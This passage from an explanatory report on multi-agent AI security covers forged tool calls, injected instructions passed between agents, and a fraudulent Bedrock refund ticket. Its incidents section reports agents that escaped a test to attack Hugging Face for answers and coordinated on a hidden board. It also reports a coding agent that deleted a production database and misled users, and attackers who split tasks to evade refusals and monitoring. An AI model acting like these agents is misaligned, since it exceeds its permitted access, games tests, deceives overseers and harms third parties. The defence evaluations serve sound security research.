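An agent's software can also accept a false record without any model reading it. To use a tool, a model writes a structured request called a tool call, and ordinary software carries it out. At the Black Hat security conference in August 2026, Hedi Ingber and Aviyam Ivgi showed that products from Amazon Web Services (AWS), Google and Vercel could accept forged tool calls. The Hacker News' *AWS, Google, and Vercel Agent Flaws Let Attackers Trigger Tools* (2026) explains that the software checked whether the data looked like a tool call, but not whether a model had produced it.

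The attacker needed a different kind of access for each product. Any logged-in remote user who could send a request to the AWS service could exploit its flaw. Google's flaws required control over stored session records or over function calls written by the user, and Vercel's required untrusted code already running in the agent's sandbox. AWS rated its flaw 8.6 out of 10 for severity and fixed the managed service without requiring customers to act. Google and Vercel also released fixes. On 5 August, a similar shortcut was still present in Strands, AWS's open-source agent software. It is dangerous only if an application lets outsiders submit structured messages or change the stored history.

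A forged tool call closely resembles fabricated state because it is a false record that the model has made a decision. But the attack exploits a missing check in the software and does not need to persuade the model, so it is not a behavioural attack. In several of these attacks the model never ran, so training it to be more suspicious would have made no difference.

### Requests that borrow an agent's trust

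In October 2026, news outlets covered a series of attacks by the independent security researcher Syed Anas Mohiuddin. The Russian-language report *ИИ-агенты могут передавать друг другу вредоносные команды через MCP* lists systems connected with Google, JPMorgan Chase, Weaviate, Rapid7, a French government digital service and the US federal government. The weaknesses were in how agents interact, including through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting AI applications to tools and data.

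The attack begins when an agent reads content that contains a malicious instruction. It passes the instruction to another agent as an ordinary task. The second agent carries it out because the request comes from inside the organisation, though it might have refused the same request from an outsider. In some cases the final step is server-side request forgery, in which the attacker gets a server to contact an internal service that is unreachable from outside. In the refund team, the coder might read a web page containing a malicious instruction and ask the deployer to fetch data from an internal address that the deployer can reach but the attacker cannot.

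The most serious of the scored flaws was in Google's MCP Toolbox for Databases, which connects agents to databases. The toolbox followed redirects without checking where they led, so a request to a permitted server could end up at an internal one. Google fixed this by restricting which network addresses the tool may contact. In September, Rapid7 fixed a flaw with a severity score of 2.7 out of 10 in one of its tools. The news reports give no scores for the other organisations' flaws.

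NVD's *CVE-2026-14540 Detail* (2026), an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, matches the Google flaw. It lists versions 0.3.0 to 1.4.0 as affected and gives Google's severity score of 8.0. Google's rating also indicates that the company knew of no attempts to exploit the flaw. The entry describes a conventional request forgery that either an attacker or a malicious prompt could trigger. It does not mention a second agent, so the score measures the danger of unchecked redirects rather than of agents trusting one another.

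Evidence for the role of trust comes from Mohiuddin's demonstrations. The news reports give no success rates for these and don't describe a comparison in which an outsider sends the same request directly to the second agent. Lupinacci and colleagues' experiment also lacked this comparison.

In *Security Considerations for Model Context Protocol (MCP) Implementations in AI Agent Systems* (Syed, 2026), a June draft for internet engineers, Mohiuddin sets out the steps of an attack he calls "protocol pivoting", because the attacker enters through one protocol and uses the trust gained there to act through another. A hidden instruction first makes an agent use a tool on an internal service. The agent then delegates a task to a second agent, which inherits the first one's trust and negotiates with an outside service under the first one's identity. An attack that starts with a poisoned document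 can therefore end in impersonation. *Protocol Pivoting* (2026) also describes the reverse, in which a malicious agent impersonates another to gain access to tools.

Markus Vervier of the security company X41 D-Sec objects that this is essentially prompt injection. That is a fair description of how the attack starts, since the one in Mohiuddin's draft begins with an injected instruction. But it leaves out the later step, in which one agent obeys another because they belong to the same organisation. A company that checked only documents arriving from outside could not stop the request at that step. Google's fix applies under either description because it limits where the tool can connect, regardless of who asks. However, it protects only that tool, and the agents would still trust each other when using a different one.

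### A fraudulent ticket on Amazon Bedrock

*When an Attacker Meets a Group of Agents*, by the security company Palo Alto Networks' research group Unit 42, describes attacks on Amazon Bedrock, a service on which companies build teams of agents. Unit 42 attacked a sample AWS application for managing energy use. A supervisor agent divided the work among three specialist agents, which forecast energy consumption, advised on solar panels and managed peak demand. The attacker was an ordinary user who could talk to the application's chatbot.

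The researchers first worked out how the application passed requests between its agents. In one mode, the supervisor handles every request. In the other, a router sends simple requests straight to a specialist. The supervisor had instructions not to reveal information about its tools or agents, but it still described the specialists' abilities in enough detail for the researchers to work out what each one did when they asked in general terms. The researchers then worded requests to reach a chosen specialist unchanged.

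Unit 42 researchers got one specialist agent to describe its own instructions and another to list its tools and the inputs each tool needed. In the most harmful example, the solar panel agent created a fraudulent support ticket that gave the attacker a refund and free credits. The ticket tool should have been available only for solar panel problems that the agent couldn't solve itself. Nobody lost money, because Unit 42 ran the application in its own accounts.

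The agents used default instructions. Unit 42 had turned off Bedrock's pre-processing stage, which checks and classifies a user's input before the agents see it, and Guardrails, a set of filters that includes one for prompt attacks. Turning on the prompt-attack filter stopped all the attacks, and Amazon's security team agreed that both protections work against the attacks when customers configure them properly. Unit 42 found no vulnerability in Bedrock itself.

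The study therefore shows the risk of leaving protections off, but not that Bedrock's customers are generally exposed. It is also only limited evidence that the filter works, because Unit 42 developed these attacks with the filter off, and an attacker who knew it was on could try different wording. All the agents ran on one model, Amazon Nova Premier.

### Secrets from a live coding project

Elad Meged of Novee Security attacked coding agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on those companies' own projects. Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets* (2026) describes a typical attack. An outsider submits a change to the project with what looks like a tidy bug report. The agent finds commands in the report, gets approval to run them and publishes the output. Each decision is reasonable by itself, but together they can reveal secrets.

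Meged obtained secrets from Anthropic's project. Anthropic paid for the findings and fixed each vulnerability, but Meged learned from each fix where to look next. Google's software failed to enforce a restriction that the operator had set, and Google's advisory gives the flaw the maximum severity score of 10.

The weakness in OpenAI's Codex was the closest to fabricated state. When several stages of a job share a workspace, a later stage trusts what an earlier one wrote, just as the deployer trusts the refund team's task log. Unlike the Bedrock study, Meged's tests used live projects and the configurations that the vendors supplied or recommended. They show that a skilled researcher could carry out such attacks, but not that a criminal had done so.

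### Agents that followed their peers

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test left the test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to look for the test's answers. No outsider had compromised the agents. OpenAI researchers described the events at Black Hat on 5 August, and Anderson summarises their account for the Cooperative AI Foundation in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*.

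They coordinated through a hidden message board they had set up and began to call themselves a "swarm". In its written reasoning, one agent gave "peers doing it" as a reason to continue the attack. By contrast, the agent in Check Point's controlled test of peer influence never mentioned its teammates.

Anderson thinks the group made individual agents behave worse, but says it is unclear by how much. An agent was unlikely to discover the message board unless it was already looking for ways to cheat, so its peers' conduct may have served as an excuse for something it would have done anyway. The agents could also have behaved alike because they had similar training and faced the same task. Repeating the test in a sealed environment, with and without the message board, could help separate these explanations.

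There is better evidence that the agents helped one another in practice. Some used attack methods that others had posted, which may have let them succeed where they would have failed alone. OpenAI cleared the original board without noticing what it was, and the agents eventually set up another.

OpenAI had switched off its monitoring for these tests and was using models with a reduced tendency to refuse cybersecurity tasks. The incident is therefore weak evidence of how often agents would do this in ordinary use, or whether a monitor would have caught them. Outside investigations were still under way in late August. OpenAI believes that training agents to work under an orchestrator contributed a good deal to their readiness to defer to other agents. If so, training agents to work well in a team may also make them more likely to go along with a team that is doing something wrong.

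Anderson compares this with an incident that the UK AI Security Institute announced the day before OpenAI's talk. During cybersecurity testing, Anthropic's Mythos 5 pressed the maintainer of a real open-source project to accept malicious code. Copies of the model coordinated through public code repositories, even across separate test runs, and used accounts that other agents had created. Account names therefore did not reliably identify which agent was acting, even though no outsider had stolen an identity.

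### Confirmed hostile use

In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a hacking group known as GTG-1002 had used Claude for cyber espionage. The group had Claude split the work into tasks that looked harmless and assign them to other Claude agents. Anderson reports that this got past both the models' refusals and Anthropic's monitoring, because no single task revealed the campaign's purpose.

However, the attackers ran these agents themselves, rather than taking over an agent in a victim's team and using it to mislead the other agents. None of the other cases above is confirmed to involve a criminal hijacking an agent in this way either. The agents under test started the two incidents at OpenAI and the UK AI Security Institute, and researchers carried out the remaining attacks.

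Such a crime could be hard to recognise because, as Infobae points out in its report on Mohiuddin's work, every agent in the chain may be doing what its designers intended. The first receives an instruction, the second treats it as a legitimate task, and the third takes an action it has permission for. A company that looked only for forbidden actions could record the theft as normal work.

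## How far these attacks differ from conventional malware

Conventional malware is a program that an attacker gets onto someone else's computer, often through a software flaw. Antivirus scanners look for the program, patches close the flaw, and access rules limit what the program can reach. The strongest claim for a difference is that none of these defences would stop a behavioural attack, because it involves no program to find, no flaw to close and no forbidden action to block. Schroeder de Witt calls the threats "fundamentally different" from those that existing security deals with. They arise from the way agents interact, so securing each agent separately would not remove them.

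The refund team shows why this is plausible. When the compromised tester records "passed" for tests it never ran, the entry has the right format, the tester has permission to write it, and the deployer has permission to publish the form. The table compares this kind of attack with typical malware.

| | Typical malware | Behavioural attack | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| What carries it | A program | An ordinary message, request or record | Some behavioural attacks end by running a program |
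| What it exploits | A software flaw | An agent's readiness to trust and help | Some malware relies on a person opening a file |
| Whose permissions it uses | Those of the infected user or program, or higher ones gained through another flaw | Those of every agent that believes it | Intruders also use stolen passwords |
| Whether copies are identical | Often | Seldom, because agents reword what they pass on | Some malware rewrites itself, and some messages include an order to copy them exactly |
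| Whether it succeeds | Usually, if the computer has the flaw | Some of the time | Some software exploits only crash the target |
| How defenders detect it | Known files and suspicious activity | Checks of claims against the facts, and patterns across many messages | Modern security software also looks for patterns |
| What counts as removal | Deleting the program and closing the way in | Also correcting every record and decision that relied on the false claim | Malware can leave altered data behind too |

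Every row has exceptions, but the differences in success and removal change a defender's work the most. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) contrasts prompt injection with older attacks on databases and operating systems, whose outcome is predictable. A language model may obey a malicious instruction on one occasion and ignore it on the next, which makes a repair harder to test. After a patch, one careful retest often shows whether a software flaw is still there. But even 30 failed attempts don't prove that a prompt injection has been fixed, because an attack that works one time in ten has about a 4% chance of failing 30 times in a row.

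An administrator can remove most malware by wiping the computer and restoring a clean backup. But if the shop's owner shuts down the tester, its false "passed" remains wherever other agents have repeated it. A backup helps only if the owner knows when the first false entry appeared, and restoring the backup also discards the legitimate work done since.

### What signatures, patches and access rules still catch

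A file signature is a pattern that identifies a known malicious program. It works because the program is harmful wherever it appears, but a message such as "all 42 tests passed" can be true at one time and false at another. A scanner cannot tell which from the words alone, so someone has to check whether the tests ran. Rewording also makes detection harder, as when the intermediary on Microsoft's platform turned an attacker's short instruction into a friendly questionnaire.

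Signatures remain useful when an attack includes a program. If a false error report leads a team to run malware whose signature is already in a scanner's database, the scanner can block it. Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026) mentions 336 malicious plugins in the marketplace for OpenClaw, the agent software that Shapira and colleagues used. Some were programs that stole passwords while posing as trading bots. But a plugin can also do harm through its written description, which an agent reads as guidance. Microsoft treats this as a new kind of supply-chain attack because it changes an agent's behaviour without altering any program file.

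A patch corrects a specific mistake in software. The deployer agent's trust in the tester agent isn't that kind of mistake, because the team needs it to divide its work. Training a model to be more suspicious only changes how often an attack works.

Agents still run on ordinary software, which has many of the usual flaws. Microsoft cites an audit that found 512 vulnerabilities in OpenClaw, including one that let an attacker run code on a user's computer after a single click. In 2025, security researchers and companies registered 99 vulnerabilities in software for the Model Context Protocol. An attacker who breaks into the software that carries the agents' messages doesn't need to persuade any of the agents.

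Access rules control who may do what, but they do not check whether the reason for an action is true. Human approval, which is itself a kind of access rule, was the weakness that Microsoft's testers exploited most consistently over a year of staged attacks. Their methods included splitting a harmful action into steps, none of which clearly needed review, and planting misleading information early in a session to influence later decisions. No single step looked abnormal in either case, so a defender would have had to analyse the whole session, which most of the systems could not do.

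Even so, access rules limit how much harm an attack can do, although they don't make the deployer less likely to accept a false report. The tester cannot publish anything itself, and if the deployer's credentials cover only the refund page, a false "passed" cannot affect the rest of the site.

### Older attacks that relied on lies

Malware used fabricated state and impersonation before language models existed. Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in 2010, sabotaged uranium centrifuges at Natanz in Iran by interfering with the industrial controllers that ran them. It replayed recordings of normal readings during the sabotage, so the operators saw nothing wrong and left the machines running. It also impersonated legitimate software, using files its makers had signed with keys stolen from two Taiwanese hardware companies. Windows accepted the signatures as genuine.

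Stuxnet nevertheless depended on programs and software flaws, including several in Windows that Microsoft did not yet know about. Its makers also needed detailed knowledge of the plant's equipment. Once researchers had copies of the worm, antivirus companies could detect it and Microsoft could patch Windows. The tester in the refund team can deceive the other agents with one plausible line in a log, which takes far less skill, and there is no software flaw to patch. Attackers used false reports before agents existed, but the comparison suggests that agents have made them much easier to produce.

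Exploiting trust isn't new either. The ILOVEYOU worm of 2000 was an email attachment that, when opened, sent itself to the victim's contacts, so it arrived from someone the recipient knew. Some intruders use no malware at all. They log in with a stolen password and use the administration tools already on the computer, a practice known as "living off the land". Each command may be one the account's real owner could legitimately run. Security teams have responded by looking for unusual behaviour, such as a login at an odd hour followed by a large download, so they already have some experience of attacks in which each action is permitted.

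Fraudsters have also long posed as chief executives or suppliers to get employees to send money. The employee who makes the payment has permission to make it, just as the deployer has permission to publish. Brodt and colleagues include a similar case involving an agent. In November 2024, someone obtained $47,000 from Freysa, an AI agent that controlled a cryptocurrency wallet, with the help of tricks such as posing as an administrator. (Freysa was a public contest in which people paid to attempt this, so the money was a prize.)

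### Prompts that do the work of malware

Brodt and colleagues argue against a sharp distinction because, in their view, malicious prompts have developed into a form of malware, which they call "promptware". They divide an attack into seven stages. The attacker gets a prompt into the system and overcomes the model's refusals. The prompt can then gather information about its surroundings, persist in memory, receive new instructions and spread to other systems before it causes damage. An attack can skip or combine stages.

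Some of these attacks closely resemble conventional malware. In an October 2024 demonstration, an attacker planted an instruction in ChatGPT's long-term memory to keep fetching new commands from a GitHub page. The attacker could then change ChatGPT's instructions remotely, much as criminals control infected computers. In a March 2024 demonstration, malicious text made AI email assistants copy it into outgoing messages, which infected the recipients' assistants.

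The researchers examined 36 incidents and studies from February 2023 to January 2026. The three from 2023 had at most three stages, while several later ones had five. The abstract reports that at least 21 had four or more stages, which the paper's list of cases supports, although the introduction gives the figure as at least 15. Most of the cases were demonstrations rather than crimes, so some of the growth in stages may reflect what researchers chose to demonstrate.

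This is good evidence that a prompt can do much of what malware does. It is weaker evidence about agents that deceive one another, because only one of the 36 cases has a multi-agent system as its stated target. The same defences may also not work, even though the attacks have the same stages as malware. For example, a virus scanner will find a hidden program but not a false memory entry, although both persist.

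The distinction is weakest when a behavioural attack ends in ordinary malicious code. Trail of Bits' *Hijacking multi-agent systems in your PajaMAS* (2025) presents demonstrations based on Triedman and colleagues' attack, which ends with agents running an attacker's program. Trail of Bits considers this a variant of prompt injection, a view close to Markus Vervier's objection to the idea of "protocol pivoting". Brodt and colleagues add that once the attacker's code is running, it can begin a second, conventional attack. Scanners and patches then matter as much as they do against conventional malware, but investigators also have to find out what information each agent was relying on.

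### Is insider fraud a closer comparison?

An employee who commits fraud uses genuine access, knows how colleagues normally write to each other and needs no malware. A compromised agent has the same advantages. *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026), a presentation by one of the leaders of OWASP's work on agents, describes rogue agents as "autonomous insider threats" and advises operators to treat unusual behaviour accordingly.

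The comparison is useful because companies have long limited what one dishonest employee can do. They require two people to approve a large payment, and some banks make employees take holidays so that a substitute sees their accounts. In the refund team, a second agent could rerun the tests, or the owner could occasionally replace the tester.

Both remedies assume that the second person is unlikely to fail in the same way as the first, but copies of one model often share their errors. Gradient Institute also warns of conformity bias, in which agents reinforce one another's errors instead of judging independently. A substitute tester that runs on the same model and reads the same poisoned file may repeat the original false report.

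An attacker who knows which model an agent runs on can also test thousands of messages in private on a copy of the agent and send only the best one, much as Papadopoulos and colleagues bred their "mind viruses". A fraudster who telephones an accountant, by contrast, may get only one or two chances before the accountant becomes suspicious. Testing helps less if the attacker doesn't know the model or the agent's instructions.

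Many of these attacks resemble social engineering, the manipulation of people into giving away information or access, more than insider fraud. A dishonest employee usually wants something and may fear losing a job or going to prison, but an agent that has read a poisoned file may be trying to do its work properly, like an honest clerk deceived by a fraudster. Insider fraud is the better comparison when the attacker controls an agent and uses it to mislead the others over time.

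Some of the differences help the defender. With an agent, unlike an employee, a company can restore an earlier state, read everything the agent wrote, and send it the same message hundreds of times to see what changes its behaviour.

### Where the OWASP list places these attacks

Many companies plan their security around published lists of risks. In December 2025, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit known for these, published a list of the top ten risks for agentic applications, with contributions from more than 100 experts (OWASP, 2025). Three of the list's categories are especially relevant here, and Sotiropoulos gives an example of each.

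| Category | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure inter-agent communication | Messages that an attacker can forge, alter or replay | An attacker registers a fake agent with a copied description, and other agents send it instructions |
| Cascading failures | One fault or malicious event that spreads and does more harm as it goes | A detection agent mistakes normal traffic for an attack, and other agents shut down parts of the network |
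| Rogue agents | Compromised or misaligned agents that depart from their purpose, collude or copy themselves | A Replit coding agent deleted a production database and then gave misleading answers about it |

OWASP has no separate category for fabricated state. A false lesson planted in shared memory belongs under a fourth category, memory and context poisoning. A tester that falsely reports "passed" could count as a rogue agent, and the false report becomes a cascading failure once other agents act on it. Impersonation can fall under inter-agent communication or identity and privilege abuse. The categories overlap because some describe a weakness and others describe a culprit or a consequence. For example, SC Media reports that OWASP defines cascading failures by how an initial defect grows into system-wide harm, so the category applies whatever caused the defect.

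How a company classifies an attack can affect which remedy it chooses. If a tester deliberately reports a false result and the company classifies this as insecure communication, it may add signatures and encryption. These would protect the report from tampering in transit, but the result would already be false when the tester sent it.

Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025) insist in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* that these "are not theoretical risks". They name a real incident or exploit for six of the ten categories, but not for insecure inter-agent communication or cascading failures. Their example for rogue agents, the Replit case, involved no attacker. The list therefore shows that many specialists take attacks between agents seriously, but it adds little evidence that criminals are carrying them out.

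Other catalogues group these risks differently. In a draft scoring scheme, OWASP treats cascading failures and identity impersonation as separate core risks and adds the difficulty of tracing what agents did. FINOS's *Multi-agent collaboration compromise*, an entry in a catalogue for the financial industry, combines impersonation, contaminated shared resources and cascades into one threat. It lists isolating agents and their memory from one another as the control. Isolation could stop the tester's claim from reaching other teams, but the deployer would still need to know whether the tests had passed.

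### How sixteen frameworks scored

In *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (March 2026), Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty tried to measure how well existing guidance covers multi-agent threats. They compiled an 86-chapter technical description of such systems and used a generative AI model to identify about 1,700 possible threats in it. A professional with an Nvidia certification in agentic AI reviewed these for plausibility and scope. The researchers then organised the threats into 193 items and scored 16 frameworks on each one, giving 1 for minimal guidance, 2 for moderate or indirect guidance, and 3 for a direct and specific remedy.

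The table shows the four frameworks with the widest coverage.

| Framework | Items with a score of 2 or 3 | Items with a score of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| OWASP's agentic security guidance | 65.3% | 14.5% |
| US Defense Department's generative AI toolkit | 62.2% | 4.7% |
| ATFAA-SHIELD, a threat model for AI agents | 62.2% | 3.1% |
| MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI | 52.8% | 9.8% |

Even OWASP's guidance offers a direct remedy for only about one item in seven. The lowest-ranked framework, from the Defense Department's innovation unit, offers at least moderate guidance on 6.2% of items.

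Across all 16 frameworks, the average score for exploitation of trust between agents was 1.37, the third lowest of nine categories. The lowest, at 1.23, was for threats that arise because agents do not behave the same way every time. Memory poisoning had the highest average, at 1.58. Some low scores are unsurprising because several frameworks predate the wide use of agents. The EU cybersecurity agency's framework, for example, came out in June 2023 and does not cover prompt injection.

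The abstract also states that no framework achieves majority coverage of any single category. This conflicts with the study's scores, because a framework that covers 65% of all items must cover more than half of at least one category. The statement could be true only if "coverage" meant direct remedies alone.

The study's ranking of frameworks is more useful than its percentages. Each of the 193 items counts equally, whether it concerns impersonation or an obscure planning algorithm, so a different list of threats would give different figures. Nguyen and colleagues caution that the items are plausible attacks, not necessarily confirmed vulnerabilities.

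The study also cannot show whether multi-agent threats are new. Its prompts required the AI model to explain why each threat was qualitatively different from known risks to single AI systems, which was bound to make the threats look distinctive. The scores also measure only what guidance a framework contains, so a framework could receive a 3 for a remedy that nobody has tested.

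## Which defences have been tested and what they achieve

Researchers have tested four kinds of defence: verifying agents' identities and limiting what each may do; changing who can influence whom and how votes count; detecting and isolating suspect agents; and tracking where information came from. The refund team's compromised tester, which records "passed" for tests it never ran, is a hard case for all four because it uses its own name and has permission to write the entry.

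| Defence | Impersonation | Fabricated state | Cascading failure | The tester's false "passed" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity and authority | Stops forged names and invented approvals | Does not detect it | Limits the damage each agent can do | Misses it |
| Connections and votes | Helps only if someone controls who may join | Helps if several agents can check the same fact | Slows the spread | Catches it only if other agents also run the tests |
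| Detection and isolation | May notice unusual behaviour | May notice a report that contradicts other records | Stops it if detection comes early | May catch it |
| Provenance | Exposes approvals that came from ordinary text | Exposes claims with no source behind them | Shows which later work relied on the claim | Catches it if the deployer needs a record from the test software |

### Proving identity and limiting authority

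A valid signature shows who sent a message but not whether the message is true. Software checks the signature using only the message, the signature itself and the sender's public key, so a false report that tests ran can still have a valid signature.

If the test software itself signed the result, along with an identifier for the version of the code it had tested, the deployer could reject any "passed" that the tester had merely typed. But a tester that can edit the test files could still replace the tests with ones that always pass.

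Limits on authority work well against invented approvals. *AGATE* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a checkpoint between agents and their tools. An approval counts only if the software that runs the agent reports it as a real approval event, so no message or document can create one. Each approval covers one exact request, expires after a set time and can be used only a limited number of times. Ordinary code makes the decision, so an attacker cannot change it by persuading a model.

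If the tester claimed that a human manager had approved the release, AGATE would find no such approval. But the deployer has standing permission to publish, and AGATE does not check whether the tests passed. It also relies on the operator's settings, its own connections to the agent software and the channel that delivers approvals. Checks on Agent Cards have a similar limit, since an agent with a flawless card can still lie after joining.

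Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *PropGuard*, compared several defences on teams of GPT-4o-mini agents connected in four arrangements. In one attack, compromised agents argued for a wrong answer to a common-sense question. In the others, agents received malicious tool output or false passages in their memory. The table shows the share of agents that each attack compromised, averaged over the four arrangements.

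| Defence | Arguing for a false answer | Malicious tool output | Poisoned memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51% | 45% | 36% |
| AgentSafe (checks permissions) | 51% | 15% | 35% |
| G-Safeguard (cuts suspects' connections) | 27% | 22% | 15% |
| PropGuard (traces and repairs) | 18% | 8% | 6% |

AgentSafe cut the success of tool attacks by two thirds but made no difference to false answers. This makes sense because an agent can argue for a false answer without taking any forbidden action. PropGuard's developers ran the comparison, so it may favour their defence.

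### Changing connections and votes

G-Safeguard uses a trained detector to find suspicious agents and then cuts their outgoing connections. It roughly halved the success of all three attacks, but cutting connections can also stop the team from working. *When Agents Go Rogue* (Xu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested it on questions that five specialised agents had to answer together. The team finished 68% of tasks, down from 96%, because the other agents could not replace a missing specialist, just as nobody would test the form if the refund team cut off its tester.

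A less demanding defence is to have agents vote before they discuss the question. In an example from Yan and colleagues, three of eight agents were compromised. The five honest agents answered correctly at first, giving the correct answer a five-to-three majority, but all five switched to the wrong answer after one round of discussion. The team would have been right if it had counted only the answers given before the discussion. Lee and colleagues' experiment with three liars among seven agents also supports voting first.

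An early vote would not expose the false "passed", because only the tester runs the tests. The shop would need several testers, preferably running on different models, and would have to pay for each to do the same work.

### Tracing the spread and repairing affected agents

PropGuard uses a record of each agent's inputs, memory, tool results and outputs in every round. It first scores the agents' responses for risk and selects the three most suspicious. A small language model trained on simulated attacks then follows the connections from those responses to find where the problem came from and where it spread. GPT-4o-mini examines the agents on that path and classifies each one as affected by the attack or not.

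PropGuard next repairs the earliest affected agents, for example by removing a false passage from memory or having an agent answer again without the malicious instruction. It then reruns every later step that depended on them. In the eight-agent example, it repaired three of the 24 responses and replayed the rest of the discussion. All eight agents then gave the correct answer.

Across all arrangements and five sets of tests, attacks compromised 23% to 56% of agents without a defence and 5% to 21% with PropGuard. The defence success rate for the task as a whole was 75% to 97% with PropGuard and 43% to 77% without it. Replacing PropGuard's repair step with cutting off the affected agents lowered this rate from 97% to 87% against tool attacks and from 93% to 85% against poisoned memory.

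In a second example, PropGuard recovered from a bad start. Three of eight agents had false memories about whether light fixtures count as a fixed asset in accounting. By the last round, honest agents had the highest risk scores, and all three starting points were wrong. PropGuard still traced the false claim back to the three poisoned agents, but it also treated one honest agent as a source. This mistake did little harm, because the honest agent answered again and was still right. Yan and colleagues chose both examples to illustrate the method, so the examples do not show how often it recovers this well.

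The memory test may have been easier than real work. Poisoned agents had extra passages in memory, while honest agents had only the question, and the instructions for GPT-4o-mini describe this difference as a likely sign of poisoning. Members of a real team normally know different things, so the same rule could make an honest tester look compromised for having test results that nobody else has seen. The main results also come only from teams under attack, so they cannot show how often PropGuard would interfere with a team that is not under attack.

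PropGuard could catch the false "passed" if the record of the tester's tool calls showed that no test had run. This requires a complete record that the tester cannot alter, and the models that examine the record must not follow any malicious instructions in it. Because PropGuard checks the team after several rounds of work, the deployer would also have to wait for the result before publishing.

### Reading a model's internal activations

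AcMAS, a system from Xu and colleagues, checks an agent's activations rather than the text it writes. Activations are the numbers that each layer of a language model computes as it produces a response. AcMAS takes the list of activations from the final layer at the end of the response and compares it with an average from runs known to be clean. The distance between the two lists is one minus their cosine similarity, so it is zero when they point in the same direction. AcMAS flags an agent when the distance exceeds 0.12.

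It then has the agent respond again while it pushes the agent's activations towards the average. If h is the agent's list of activations and μ is the average, the corrected list is h + λ(μ − h). The strength λ rises from 0 at a distance of 0.12 to 1 at 0.35, so at a distance of 0.235 the activations move halfway to the average. The agent stays in the team, so the team doesn't lose a specialist.

The table shows how often teams running on the open model GPT-OSS-20B gave the correct answer.

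| Condition | Common-sense questions | School mathematics | Questions needing several steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 98.9% | 82.8% | 62.1% |
| Attack, no defence | 16.1% | 9.0% | 4.4% |
| Attack, G-Safeguard | 78.9% | 63.9% | 35.5% |
| Attack, AcMAS | 98.6% | 81.3% | 61.9% |

AcMAS wrongly flagged 4% to 7% of normal agents. G-Safeguard wrongly flagged 20% to 26% of them when agents worked in fixed rounds, and 45% to 50% when each agent worked at its own pace.

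Even a low false-alarm rate makes at least one false alarm likely over a long job. If four agents give ten responses each and every check has an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, 87% of runs will have at least one. With AcMAS, a false alarm causes one extra response, which adds about 12% to the time the model normally takes. A defence that isolates agents would instead remove a healthy agent from the team.

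The low false-alarm rate also depends on the agents doing the kind of task the average was computed from. When Xu and colleagues computed the average from common-sense questions and used it on tasks with tools, AcMAS flagged every normal agent. The rate fell to 7% only after they added 300 clean runs of the new task. They say computing a new average takes just 50 to 100 clean runs, but an operator would have to know that no attacker was present in any of them.

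Given this sensitivity, AcMAS may partly be detecting the attacking agents' instructions rather than their false belief. In the memory attack that Xu and colleagues describe, the attacking agents have different standing instructions from the honest ones, including an order to convince the others. A fairer test would give honest agents equally varied instructions and let them argue for true answers.

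AcMAS might notice a tester whose instructions an attacker had changed. But pushing the tester's activations back towards normal would not run the missing tests, so the planner should have them rerun rather than just accept a corrected reply. AcMAS also needs access to the model's activations, which companies normally don't have when they use a commercial model over the internet. Xu and colleagues leave open how well AcMAS would withstand an attacker who shifted an agent's activations gradually to avoid detection.

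### Tracking where information came from

Zhang and colleagues use an example to show why a defence must track where data came from as well as check whether an agent may use a tool. An agent reads a file and copies a value from it into a public internet record, as its instructions require. Both steps are routine, but if the value is a password, anyone who can read the record now has it.

*SafeFlow* (Dai, Ying and colleagues, 2026) tracks such information through a whole team of agents. A language model labels requests and data, for instance to mark a password or an attempt to override instructions, and the labels stay attached when one agent passes information to another. Before an agent does something irreversible, such as sending data outside or deleting a file, SafeFlow checks the information's whole path against fixed rules. For example, it blocks data from a protected source from reaching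 an outside recipient unless the task requires this and the recipient is authorised.

SafeFlow reduced the average attack success rate from 69.3% to 12.7% across four sets of tests covering prompt injection, unsafe tool use, risky code and harmful web browsing. The best of the three rival defences reduced it to 27.5%. When the researchers disguised the attacks with four existing methods for getting past a model's safeguards, the rate with SafeFlow rose to between 19% and 32%. Attacks designed specifically against SafeFlow might succeed even more often.

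SafeFlow raised the average false-alarm rate on harmless tasks from 1.4% to 5.9%, and the share of harmless tasks that teams completed fell by four to five percentage points. In attacks, it added an average of 3.7 language-model calls and 8.8 seconds. SafeFlow relies on the software that reports the agents' actions, and a correct rule can fail if a model attaches the wrong label.

SafeFlow would probably miss the tester's false "passed" because the tester reveals no secret, publishing the form is part of the task, and the live site is an authorised destination. The shop could add a rule that every release needs a result directly from the test software. SafeFlow lets operators add such labels and rules, but someone has to foresee which claims need a source.

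Tracking is also difficult because a language model can use information without copying it. AGATE compares fragments of text to recognise data that has moved, and in the tests, rewriting the data was enough to evade it. The comparison also led AGATE to block at least one action in six of 11 harmless file-processing scenarios.

Other systems track the path information takes and ignore its wording. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of such systems, describes Fides, which labels information by how secret and how trustworthy it is and enforces the labels as the agent works. If the tester had read an untrusted web page before writing "passed", the entry could carry a warning even though it repeated nothing from the page. But so might every other entry the tester wrote after reading the page. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) criticises Fides for treating the existence of a path as strong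 evidence of influence, without recovering what happened in the model's reasoning. An operator therefore has to choose between missing some influence and distrusting much sound work.

### Why more suspicion is not enough

A warning protected agents against messages that openly asked them to spread an idea, but it may not help against a message like the tester's "passed", which makes no such request. Making agents generally suspicious of one another could also lead them to dismiss an agent that disagrees with everyone else, even though that agent may be the only one that knows the truth.

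In Anthropic's test with divided facts, the right choice depended on what individual agents knew. Only groups running Mythos 5 usually chose correctly. Groups running other models were right 17% to 36% of the time, below the 50% expected by chance, so the facts that everyone shared had misled most of these groups.

A team that stops discussion to keep out liars also stops honest members from correcting a shared mistake. For example, three members of a hiring panel might prefer a candidate with an impressive CV, while the fourth has learned that the CV is false. An early vote would fail because the other three would not have heard this yet. A rule that discounts a lone dissenter would also fail, because it would discard the one fact that matters.

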